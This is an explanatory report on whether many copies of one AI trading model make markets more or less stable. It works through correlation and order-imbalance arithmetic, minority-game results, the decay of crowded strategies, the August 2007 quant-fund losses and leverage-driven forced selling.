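# Whether many copies of one AI trading model stabilise or destabilise markets

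## The question and how market stability is measured

An AI trading agent is a program that takes in market information, chooses what to buy or sell, and places the orders for its owner. Many recent ones run on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Only a few companies supply the leading models, so customers of competing brokers can have the same model trading for them. Researchers disagree about how this affects prices.

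At the end of September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Over 150,000 of them had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, the journalist Roberts (2026) described a demonstration in which the customer chose between two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, then typed instructions in plain English. The instructions ranged from buying Ford stock once to checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions held. Robinhood is offering the cheapest model for free until the end of the year, which gives many customers a reason to choose the same one.

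Suppose a thousand of these customers own shares in one carmaker and have all chosen the same model. The carmaker cuts its profit forecast, and every agent receives the headline within seconds. Nearly all of them might sell, pushing the price down much further than the news justifies. Or the model might assess such news accurately, and the price would reach its proper new level sooner than it would with human traders. Roberts raised the first possibility, that agents might move en masse into or out of an asset.

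### What copies share and where they differ

In this report, a copy is a running instance of a trading model with the same parameters as other instances. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The thousand agents in the carmaker example are copies, even though each has its own customer, account and instructions.

Identical parameters are only one of four things that traders may have in common, and it helps to keep them apart.

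- A rule. Two investors who both sell any share that has fallen 10% in a month will act alike in that situation, and may have nothing else in common.
- Parameters. Copies have in common every response that training produced, including responses to situations that nobody has tested.
- Incoming data. Traders with quite different methods may all read the same news feed, so an error in the feed reaches all of them.
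- An automatic selling rule. Many investment accounts cut their holdings once volatility or losses pass a set level, whatever the model's view of the company.

Regulators often group several of these kinds of sharing under one heading. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, uses "model uniformity" for reliance on the same model or the same data source. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI-run wealth management with separate channels for shared data and risk models, the shared language model, and automation that acts at the same time. This finer division is more useful because a remedy for one kind of sharing can leave the others in place. For example, a customer who switches to another company's model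 still reads the same headlines and may still have the same selling rule attached to the account.

Copies can also differ in their prompts, portfolios, timing and random draws. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Shared parameters most directly affect reasoning. Two copies may still subscribe to different data, keep records of different past trades and send orders at different speeds, and a copy whose customer sold last week has nothing left to sell today. Language models also normally pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different answers, whereas a traditional algorithm, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, returns the same answer every time. Private randomness, meaning a draw available to only one copy, allows identical copies to act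 differently on identical news.

Traders can also agree without being copies of the same model. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks from three models by different companies: Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In calm markets, when all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose Buy 97% of the time. So knowing whether two customers use the same model is not enough to establish whether their orders match or are independent.

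### How orders move prices

Buyers and sellers of a share rarely arrive at the same moment in equal numbers. In many markets, a dealer called a market maker fills the gap by quoting one price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. It raises both prices when buy orders pile up and it runs short of shares, and lowers them when sell orders pile up.

Net order flow, written A, is the number of buy orders minus the number of sell orders at one moment. In the simplest models each trader counts as +1 (buying) or −1 (selling), so 600 buyers and 400 sellers give A = 200. Price impact is how far an order moves the price against the person placing it. A large buyer pays more for each additional share, and a large seller receives less for each one.

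Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built a simulated market of language-model traders with the plainest possible version of this effect:

new price = old price + δ × A/N

Here N is the number of traders and δ (delta) sets how sensitive the price is to net orders. (Their traders can order more than one share, so their formula uses order volume where this one uses the number of traders.) With δ at $5 and a thousand traders, a net flow of 200 buy orders raises the price by $1. Large orders move the price little when δ is low (a deep market) and a lot when δ is high (a thin market).

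In actual markets, price impact grows more slowly than the order imbalance. Kohli uses the square-root law, an empirical regularity under which a fourfold imbalance moves the price only twice as far. If a crowd places a hundred equal orders at once, the price moves ten times as far as it would for one order under the square-root law, and a hundred times as far under the straight-line rule.

A large price move can also be correct if it reflects a change in the share's fair value, which is what the company's future profits are worth today, given what investors can know. Nobody observes fair value in a real market, which makes it hard to settle the question with market data. In a simulation the experimenter sets it, and Ross and colleagues started it at 100, raised it to 120 a third of the way through, dropped it to 90 after two thirds, and watched how closely the price followed.

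### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a market stable may have any of three properties in mind.

The most familiar measure of stability is low everyday volatility, which means that prices move little in ordinary times. Volatility is the standard deviation of price changes, usually stated as a percentage per year. Another measure is low tracking error, the average distance between the market price and fair value. A price that never moved would have no volatility, but it would have a large tracking error as soon as the company's prospects changed. The last measure is small losses on the worst days, which matters most to anyone who has borrowed to invest or might have to sell quickly.

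A market can become more stable by one of these measures and less stable by another. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders who read a mix of harmless market commentary kept the price closer to fair value (a lower tracking error) than in a market where all traders placed random orders. But volatility rose as the models' share of the market grew.

Kohli found a different split, between annual volatility and falls in bad weeks. In a simulated index of 20 stocks, with price histories resampled from real ones, annual volatility was 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market, a difference too small for a supervisor to notice. But the bad-week fall, defined as the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time, grew from 0.62% to 2.16% as the agents' share rose from 1% to 15%.

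The contrast is real but a little less stark than those figures suggest. The volatility figure covers all price movements, while the loss figure covers only what the agents add, so it is zero without them. With volatility at 19.5% a year, even the larger loss figure is smaller than an ordinary five-day price move, which is about 2.7%. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how often extreme daily moves occur, fell slightly in the same simulation. An extra 2% loss does much more damage if the agents sell when prices are already falling than if they sell in a quiet week.

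In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect this kind of trade-off in general, with calmer markets from day to day but faster and more severe crises. If they are right, one researcher measuring volatility and another measuring crashes could study the same copies and correctly report opposite results.

### From correlation to imbalance

A short calculation shows how much traders acting alike affects order flow. Copies of a model affect order flow first, and order flow then affects prices.

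Let N traders each choose +1 or −1, and suppose that over time each buys as often as it sells, so that its average action is zero. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the actions; net order flow A is their sum. Squaring that sum produces two sorts of term. There are N squares, such as a₁ × a₁, and each equals 1 whichever way the trader went. There are also N(N−1) cross-products, such as a₁ × a₂, which equal +1 when two traders choose the same side and −1 when they choose opposite sides. The average of a cross-product is the pairwise correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 for unrelated traders and 1 for identical ones. If ρ varies from pair to pair, its average over all pairs takes its place. Since A averages zero, the mean of A² is its variance:

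σ² = N + N(N−1)ρ

and dividing by N gives the volatility per trader:

σ²/N = 1 + (N−1)ρ

When every trader decides by tossing a fair coin, ρ is 0 and σ²/N equals 1. Despite its name, σ²/N describes orders, and it relates to prices only through price impact.

Even a weak correlation between traders can produce a large order imbalance. If a thousand traders have a correlation of 0.2, two of them pick the same side 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they choose independently. Volatility per trader is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, so the variance for all thousand is 200,800. The typical imbalance is the square root of the variance, about 448 orders, compared with about 32 for independent traders. The correlated traders therefore split roughly 724 to 276, and the independent traders 516 to 484.

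| Correlation ρ among 1,000 traders | Volatility per trader σ²/N | Typical imbalance (orders) | Effective number of traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 105 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 448 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last column gives the effective number of traders, N/(1+(N−1)ρ). This is the number of independent traders who, splitting the same total volume equally, would produce orders as variable as those of the correlated group. At a correlation of 0.2, the thousand customers move the market like five independent investors who each trade 200 shares at a time. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so it is almost the same for a million customers as for a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a researcher could easily miss in a small experiment, limits the effective number to 100.

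Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) observed this ceiling in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had copies of a small open model bet on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. This effective number barely changed between five copies and forty. More randomness in word choice lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, so private draws do make the copies' errors less alike, but not enough to make the copies close to independent. These correlations are between errors on quiz questions, and orders in a market could be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

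*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested choices closer to buying and selling. In the study, 11 copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the minority game, a repeated game in which the players on the less crowded side win. The correlation between their choices was 0.16, for which the formula gives a volatility per trader of 2.6; the measured value was 2.59. Because that match follows from arithmetic, the informative result is the correlation itself, which came from two short runs and is far below what Begin and colleagues measured on quiz questions.

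Ross and colleagues separate the sources of this correlation. They set aside the part of each trader's action that responds to the gap between price and fair value, then divide the variance of the rest into a component shared by all copies of one model, one shared by everyone in the market, and one specific to each trader. If these account for, say, 30%, 20% and 50% of that variance, the correlation in this part of their actions is 0.5 between two copies of one model and 0.2 between two traders with unrelated models. Using a variety of models removes only the first component. Shared news, or accounts that all run out of cash at the same time, would be enough to produce the 0.2 of the worked example even if no two traders used the same model.

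The formula does not capture a constant imbalance between buying and selling. Three models that recommended Buy every day, as Zhang's nearly did, would make identical mistakes, but their net order flow would never vary. Their orders would push steadily on the price and add nothing to σ². When traders do not buy and sell equally often, studies should report the average of A alongside its variance.

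### The two answers

Copies of one trading model may steady a market. If the model judges fair value well, all its copies will buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, which brings the price back quickly. But copies may instead unsettle a market, because they all buy or all sell at the same moment, push the price too far, and leave few independent traders to absorb the shock when the copies are wrong or have to sell.

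Both sides can accept the calculation above. A net 448 sell orders in the carmaker's shares move the price closer to fair value if it was well above it, and further away if the copies misread the headline. The two sides disagree on four points. The first is whether the copies follow an anchored strategy, which trades towards an estimate of fair value and stops when the price gets there, or a trend-following strategy, which buys after rises and sells after falls, so that its own trades can lead to more of the same. The second is whether each copy allows for the thousands of others placing the same order. The third is how often all the copies misjudge fair value at once. The fourth is whether the dangerous selling comes from the model's trading decisions or from the automatic selling rules attached to the accounts.

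## What the minority game shows about traders who choose alike

Economists and physicists have studied traders who choose alike in the minority game, a model much simpler than a stock market. The game has no news or fair value. The only feature of trading it keeps is that a choice can be less profitable when many others make it too.

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the first version of the minority game in 1994 as the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Every Thursday, a group of people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60% of them turn up, and worse than staying at home if more do. They know only how many went in past weeks. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) describes each person as having a few rules for forecasting attendance and following the one that has forecast best so far. One rule might predict the same attendance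 as last week, and another the average of the past month.

In Arthur's bar problem, no forecast can stay correct once everyone believes it. If everyone expects the bar to be empty, they all go, and if everyone expects it to be full, nobody does. Sasidevan and Dhar (2012) recount in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game* that when Arthur presented the problem at a conference, the session's chair, Paul Krugman, objected that people could simply toss a coin. Coin tossing, which gives a volatility per trader (σ²/N) of 1, is now the standard benchmark. A higher value means that the players' rules make them do worse collectively than if they chose at random.

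### The rules of the game

In 1997, Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the bar problem to two equally good options. In market terms, their minority game works like this:

1. An odd number of players, N, choose at the same moment whether to buy (+1) or sell (−1).
2. The less crowded side wins. If 600 of 1,001 players buy, the 401 sellers each gain a point.
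3. Everyone learns which side won, but not by how much. Players remember the last m winning sides, and this public history is all they have to go on.
4. Before the first round, each player receives a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. A strategy is a table with one choice for every possible history.
5. After each round, every strategy that would have picked the winning side scores a point, whether or not its owner used it. Players follow whichever of their own strategies has the highest score, and toss a coin if there is a tie.

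With m = 2 there are four possible histories. A strategy can answer each of them in two ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies. In general there are 2^m histories and 2^(2^m) strategies, so m = 3 already allows 256 and m = 4 allows 65,536. Three of the 16 look like this:

| Last two winning sides (older first) | Strategy P | Strategy Q | Strategy R |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy, buy | sell | sell | buy |
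| buy, sell | buy | sell | sell |
| sell, buy | buy | buy | sell |
| sell, sell | sell | buy | buy |

Suppose one of 101 players holds two strategies, P and Q, with equal scores, and the last two winning sides were buy and then sell. For that history, P gives "buy" and Q gives "sell". Because the scores are tied, the player tosses a coin, which picks P, and buys. 54 players buy and 47 sell, so the sellers win and Q gains a point. The history is now "sell, sell", for which Q gives "buy". Q is ahead, so the player follows it and buys again. This time 49 buy and 52 sell, so the player wins and Q gains a second point.

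Many later papers make the prize depend on the size of the imbalance. A player who takes action a (+1 or −1) receives −a × A, where A is net order flow, so a buyer loses 200 points when buyers outnumber sellers by 200. Adding this up over all players gives −A², because their actions sum to A. The players' average total loss is therefore equal to σ², as Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, point out. In this game a volatile market is also an expensive one for the people in it. (Whether real markets pay the minority is a separate question.)

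### From crowded to nearly random

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated the game with between 11 and 1,001 players, each holding two strategies. They found that volatility per trader depends almost entirely on one ratio:

α = 2^m/N

This is the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. It also indicates how much variety in strategy is available per player, since a longer history allows more substantially different strategies.

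When α is small, many players share few distinct strategies and the market does much worse than coin tossing. As α rises, σ²/N falls below 1 and reaches a minimum, then climbs slowly back towards 1. With 101 players the minimum came at a memory of six rounds, where α is 64/101, or 0.63. (Savit and colleagues, like several others, count heads on one side of the market, which makes their variances a quarter of the ones given here.)

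Large swings occur at small α even though no player imitates another. Savit and colleagues explain them by following one history through the game. The first time that "buy, sell" comes up, for example, the scores are level and the players split almost evenly. If the buyers narrowly win, every strategy that prescribes buying after this history gains a point. All the players reasonably favour the strategies that gained, so the next time the history comes up, a player sells only if both of their strategies prescribe selling, which is true of about one player in four. Roughly 750 of 1,001 players therefore buy, and they all lose. The strategies that prescribe selling then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the players split almost evenly the third time.

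These swings leave no pattern that the players can use. After any history of length m, buyers and sellers win equally often, so no player wins more than half the time in the long run. Savit and colleagues call this market efficient, in the economist's sense that competition has removed all the usable information. It is also the market with the largest imbalances, so a supervisor cannot infer from unpredictable prices that traders' orders are well balanced.

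In the simulations, the minimum is near α = 0.5. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina later calculated the exact critical value, 0.3374, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*. This value holds when there are very many players, each player has two random strategies, the prize is proportional to the imbalance, and players ignore their own effect on the outcome. Players who allow for that effect avoid the crowded region altogether. Yeung and Zhang report that the critical value rises by about 0.5 for each extra strategy per player, so it is roughly 0.84 with three strategies each.

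At the critical point, the formulas of Challet and colleagues give a volatility per trader of about 0.11. For a thousand players, the typical imbalance is 11 orders, compared with 32 if they chose by coin toss. By the formula σ²/N = 1 + (N−1)ρ, this volatility corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about −0.0009, so any two players need to choose opposite sides only slightly more often than chance to reduce the imbalance this much.

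α falls as N grows, so a market moves towards the crowded region when more people join with the same memory and the same pool of strategies, even if nobody changes their behaviour. A thousand players need a memory of eight or nine rounds to be near the critical point, and a million need about 18. The physicist Andrea Cavagna also tested the game with random digits in place of the real history. According to Yeung and Zhang, volatility hardly changed, provided that all players saw the same digits. A meaningless signal can therefore coordinate players' orders if everyone receives it at once.

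### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, explained the shape of the curve by grouping players according to the strategy they are using. Players using strategy P form a crowd, because they all make the same choice as each other whatever the history. Players using R, whose answers in the table above are the reverse of P's, always make the opposite choice and are the anticrowd. If 30 players use P and 10 use R, ten orders on each side cancel, leaving 20 orders from the crowd.

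Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, turned this into a formula. They reduce the 16 strategies for m = 2 to a representative set of eight, made up of four pairs of opposites. Any two strategies from different pairs agree on exactly two of the four histories, so their actions are uncorrelated if all histories occur equally often. The cross-products between pairs then average zero, and what remains is

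σ² = the sum, over all pairs, of (crowd − anticrowd)²

The sizes of the crowds follow from the random draw. Each player draws two strategies from the eight, with repeats allowed. A player uses the best-scoring strategy if either draw produced it, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. A player uses the worst one only if both draws produced it, with a probability of 1/64. For every 64 players, the expected numbers are these:

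| Pair of opposite strategies | Crowd | Anticrowd | Left over | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 15 | 1 | 14 | 196 |
| Second best and second worst | 13 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Third best and third worst | 11 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Fourth best and fourth worst | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 336, which is 5.25 per trader. With 640 traders, every leftover is ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large, so volatility per trader rises to 52.5. The effective number of traders is about 12 in both cases, so the larger market is no more diverse than the smaller one.

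A longer memory enlarges the pool of strategies, so fewer players hold any of the good ones and more have to use poor ones. A strategy that has scored badly is the opposite of one that has scored well, so these players form the anticrowds. Near the minimum of the curve, the anticrowds are almost as large as the crowds and offset most of the crowds' orders. With a very long memory, hardly any two players use the same strategy or opposite ones, so each crowd is a single player and volatility per trader returns to 1.

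Giving each player more strategies makes the crowded market worse. With four strategies each instead of two, 41% of players would use the best of the eight, and only one in 4,096 would have to use the worst. Challet and Zhang had already noticed that players with more strategies tended to earn less, and attributed this to confusion from frequent switching. In the crowd account, they also earn less because almost everyone can find a strategy close to the current favourite, which leaves few players on the other side.

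The extreme case is a market of identical players. Give all N of them the same strategies and the same scores, and have them break ties in the same way. There is one crowd of N and no anticrowd. Net order flow is either +N or −N in every round, its square is always N², and so

σ² = N², or σ²/N = N

provided that they buy as often as they sell. For 1,001 players, the variance is about a million. Nobody ever wins, because the minority side is empty.

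If 501 of these players use one strategy and the other 500 use its exact opposite, net order flow is +1 or −1 in every round, and σ² drops from about a million to 1. Each player still acts identically to about 500 others, so sharing a strategy makes a market volatile only when no group of similar size takes the other side.

Challet and Zhang came close to testing identical players in one of their simulations. At intervals, they replaced the worst player with a clone of the best, with its scores reset to zero. When they also replaced one of each clone's strategies with a new random one, imbalances shrank over time. When the clones were exact, copies of one player eventually made up the whole population, and the result was "tremendous waste". Even these clones could choose differently for a while, because their scores could favour different strategies.

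Copies of a language model do not always choose alike. The 11 copies tested by Chong and colleagues had a volatility per trader of 2.59, but it would have been 11 if they had all made the same choice in every round.

### What happens to the winnings

A strategy that beats the crowd becomes less valuable as more people adopt it, and beyond some point it loses money. Chong and colleagues measured this in groups of 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, winners gained a point and losers lost one. A single Pro agent finished 0.11 points per round ahead of the others. The lead disappeared with two or three Pro agents (−0.02 and −0.04), and six Pro agents trailed the smaller model by 0.33.

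Their explanation needs only a little algebra. Suppose that after a given history the weaker players lean towards one side, which each of them chooses with probability ½ + ε. The stronger players detect this and choose the other side with probability q. If a share f of all players are strong, the expected net flow per player towards the favoured side is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, the weaker players are the majority and the stronger ones win. It reaches zero at

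f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

and beyond that share the strong players are themselves the crowd. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the advantage lasts until a quarter of the players have the better model. If the model is more reliable, with q = 0.95, the limit falls to 18%. A better model therefore stops paying at a lower level of adoption, because its users act more alike.

The experiment is too small to establish the formula. Chong and colleagues predicted a threshold of 0.14 and measured 0.13, but with so few runs the prediction could have been anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25. The single Pro agent's lead was also smaller than its standard error. The reversal at six agents is not very surprising, because six of 11 players who choose the same side are the majority, and therefore lose, whether or not they have read the others correctly.

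In all these versions the players lose more than they win, and *Minority Games and stylized facts* asks why anyone would take part. Speculators in real markets can profit because some people trade for reasons other than speculation. An exporter that has to exchange its foreign earnings every month, for instance, cares little about choosing the best day. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, call such traders producers and give each of them a single strategy that never changes. The speculators in this model are ordinary players with two strategies, who can detect the producers' habits and take the other side of their trades.

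One simulation had 641 speculators, 256 possible histories and a varying number of producers. With few producers, the speculators removed every predictable pattern. The producers broke even and the speculators lost. As the number of producers grew, some predictable patterns survived, and the speculators' losses shrank and eventually became gains. When each speculator's two strategies are exact opposites, the speculators need at least 1.87 producers per possible history to profit on average, which is about 480 producers here.

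In the same model, the first speculators to join take the opposite side to the producers' predictable orders, which reduces the imbalance and saves the producers money. Once there are enough speculators to absorb those orders, additional ones mostly compete with each other. Their average gain falls and becomes a loss in the crowded region. Trading behaviour that can steady a market when few people follow it can therefore unsettle the market when many do.

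Losses may limit the crowding. Challet and colleagues also tried a version in which speculators stayed out of the market unless one of their strategies had a positive score. The game then remained close to the critical point, on its uncrowded side. This limit depends on people noticing that their strategies no longer work and then stopping.

Another possible remedy is to add traders who act at random. In the crowded region this lowers volatility per trader, but mainly because the total is divided among more traders. Suppose 100 speculators have a variance of 800, or 8 per trader. If 50 independent coin tossers join them, the variance rises to about 850, or 5.7 per trader, so the market has to absorb a slightly larger total imbalance. In the simulations, per-trader volatility fell somewhat further than in this calculation, so the random traders may also have disturbed the crowd itself.

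### Why the game does not settle the question

The crowded region of the game, where volatility per trader rises in proportion to N, supports the view that identical traders unsettle a market. More variety reduces volatility only up to the critical point. Beyond it, more variety raises volatility back towards the random level, because players lose the opposing groups that had been cancelling each other's orders. The game's market is calmest when players share a limited number of strategies and each strategy has roughly as much support as its opposite.

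The players' strategies alone do not determine volatility. Challet's *Competition between adaptive agents* reviews exact results for the region below the critical value, where σ² can be anything from 1 to the order of N², depending on how differently the players rate their strategies at the start and how sharply they react to new results. Players with very different initial scores can split almost evenly between the two sides, while players who start with equal scores and immediately adopt the leading strategy move from side to side together. This suggests that different track records could keep copies of a trading model from choosing alike for some time, if the copies give those records any weight.

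The game also leaves out fair value. Challet and Zhang say that their model is "by design without fundamentals", so it measures only how evenly the orders divide, not how far the price is from fair value. Every imbalance counts as waste, even when the sellers are right that the price should fall.

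## What crowded trades have done to returns and prices

A crowded trade is a position held by so many similar investors that their joint entry or exit moves the price. In the minority game, a player who ends up on the crowded side loses a point and starts the next round with nothing to sell. Real investors keep what they buy, and often buy it with borrowed money, so joining a crowd can cost them far more later than it did on the first day.

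As more money follows a strategy, its returns fall over the years, and its investors can lose heavily within days if many of them leave together. The slow decline in returns does the market little harm by itself, but it can push investors to borrow more, which makes a sudden joint exit more likely.

### How returns shrink as money arrives

Finance academics regularly publish strategies that would have beaten the market in the past, and anyone can then copy them. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this to test how copying affects returns. They took 97 variables that earlier studies had used to predict which shares would do best, and tracked each strategy's returns after the period its original study covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned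 1% a month in the original study would therefore have earned about 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

The period before publication matters because few outsiders could have copied the strategy by then. Some of the original results must have been luck, since a researcher who tests enough variables will find some that worked by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. Their other results fit this explanation. Returns fell most for the strategies that had looked most profitable, and fell less where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which would deter imitators.

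Later research makes the size of the crowding effect less certain. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much strategies' risk-adjusted returns deteriorate, with newer strategies deteriorating more. This could be because more money now chases each new strategy, or because researchers now search harder and find more flukes. The paper's other important predictors measure overfitting, which means tailoring a strategy to chance patterns in old data. Unpublished strategies found by mechanical searches of old data have also lost about half their returns. Crowding probably accounts for some of the decline, but the published figures do not show how much.

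McLean and Pontiff also found that a strategy's returns become more correlated with those of other published strategies after publication. This result is less famous but may matter more for market stability. Ten uncorrelated strategies count as ten separate bets, but if the correlation between them rises to 0.2, they count as only 3.6 under the effective number formula. A fund that spreads its money across published strategies may be less diversified than its manager believes.

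Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tracked a simple strategy from 1995 to 2007. It buys the stocks that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, which ignores the cost of trading more than 4,000 stocks every day, but the downward trend is clear. Meanwhile, the assets of comparable hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions) grew to over $160 billion in the database they used. Khandani and Lo attribute the lower returns to this growth, better trading technology and calmer markets.

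Managers whose clients expected the old returns could borrow to produce them. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the total value of a fund's positions divided by its own capital. The strategy needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn what it had earned with 2 to 1 in 1998.

### August 2007

In early August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost between 5% and 30% of their value. These funds used computer models to choose shares, and most of the worst hit had market-neutral portfolios, which should not lose value when the whole market falls. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price has dropped.

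Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they used their simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day it sets the position in every share by one rule:

position in a share = −(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

Here N is the number of shares, about 3,700 in 2007. If one share beat the average by 3% yesterday and another trailed it by 3%, the strategy sells the first short and buys the same amount of the second. It profits when those moves partly reverse and loses when they continue, as they would if a large fund spent several days selling the same shares. A sharp loss can therefore be evidence of an unannounced forced sale.

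| August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Simulated strategy, 2 to 1 leverage | Simulated strategy, 8 to 1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's typical daily move in 2006 had been about half a percent. With leverage of 8 to 1, roughly what Khandani and Lo thought realistic, it lost over a quarter of its capital between Tuesday and Thursday, then recovered most of the loss on Friday. A manager who kept every position and reset it to the same size each morning would have ended the week down only 1.7%. Many managers had cut their positions by Friday and missed much of the recovery.

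The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday while the strategy was losing heavily, so a supervisor who watched only the index would have missed the losses. A market-neutral fund that closes its positions sells the shares it owns and buys back an equal value of the shares it has sold short. This creates heavy net selling in the first group and heavy net buying in the second, which add up to about zero across the market. The average share price therefore hardly moves, but hundreds of individual prices move against anyone with a similar portfolio.

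Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold in a hurry, probably because of pressure from lenders or a decision to cut risk. Ordinary shareholders are unlikely to have been the sellers, because the index was rising. The rebound on Friday suggests that bad news about the companies did not cause the falls, since such news would have kept prices down. The timing also fits, because funds value their portfolios in the first days of each month, and July had brought severe losses on securities backed by US home loans. A firm that owned both these securities and shares could raise cash much faster by selling the shares.

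Comparing results by company size gives a rough test of whether crowding made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy separately in ten groups of shares, ranked by company size. Over the three days, it gained about 2.5% in the smallest companies and lost about 3.5% in the largest, but lost 8% to 9% in the third, fourth and fifth smallest groups. Quantitative funds probably held most of their positions in mid-sized companies, because the smallest were too hard to trade in volume and the largest offered little profit. However, the pattern is uneven, with a loss of only about 5% in the seventh group and almost 9% in the eighth, and Khandani and Lo had no direct measure of which shares the funds held.

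The first seller's shares fell, and so did the portfolios of other funds that had chosen the same shares. Funds could choose the same shares without copying one another because they had tested their models on the same price history and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial risk software. After two days of losses, most of them probably reduced their positions before trading opened on Thursday, a response Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

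The simulated strategy would have done the opposite, taking an even larger position after a large loss because prices had moved further in the direction it bets against. Khandani and Lo suggest that strategies of this kind had helped to calm US share prices over the previous decade. But in August 2007, many of the funds that would normally have bought the falling shares had borrowed too much to do so.

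In a second paper with the same title, based partly on records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their estimate of when the main sale began to the opening of the market on Monday, August 6. They also found signs of a 45-minute sale on August 1. A simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week, though it made money before and after. They conclude that firms acting as market makers began withdrawing capital on August 8, just as other funds needed buyers. They had called their first explanation tentative, and they still call the later one a conjecture because the evidence remains indirect.

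### How a joint exit feeds itself

Khandani and Lo's account describes a loop that can begin with any loss and carry on without further bad news:

1. The price of something that a fund owns falls.
2. The fund's lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or a smaller position, because the assets securing the loan are now worth less. A fund's own risk limit can have the same effect.
3. The fund sells whatever it can sell quickly, which may not be what lost money.
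4. The sale pushes the price down further.
5. Other funds that own the same asset lose money too. Some of them reach their own limits, and the loop returns to step 2.

The size of the forced sale follows from the fund's leverage. Take a fund that has $100 million of shares, $25 million of its own money and a $75 million loan, and suppose that its lender allows it to hold at most four times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, they are worth $98 million, and the fund has $23 million left after the loan. It may now hold only $92 million, so it has to sell $6 million of shares, three times what it lost. In general,

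forced sale = (L − 1) × x × V

where L is leverage (here, the value of the shares divided by the fund's own money), x is the fall in price and V is the value of the shares before the fall. Kohli gives a matching expression for accounts with an automatic selling rule, where the steepness of the rule takes the place of leverage.

Now let a whole crowd of funds hold the same shares, with V as their combined holdings, and let k be the percentage by which each $1 billion of sales lowers the price. One round of selling causes a further fall of g times the previous one, where

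g = k × (L − 1) × V

If g is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total fall is about x/(1 − g). Each case in the table starts with a 2% fall.

| Combined holdings | Leverage | Price fall per $1 billion sold | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4 | 1% | 2.9% |
| $20 billion | 4 | 1% | 5.0% |
| $20 billion | 2 | 1% | 2.5% |
| $20 billion | 4 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| $20 billion | 1 (no borrowing) | 1% | 2.0% |

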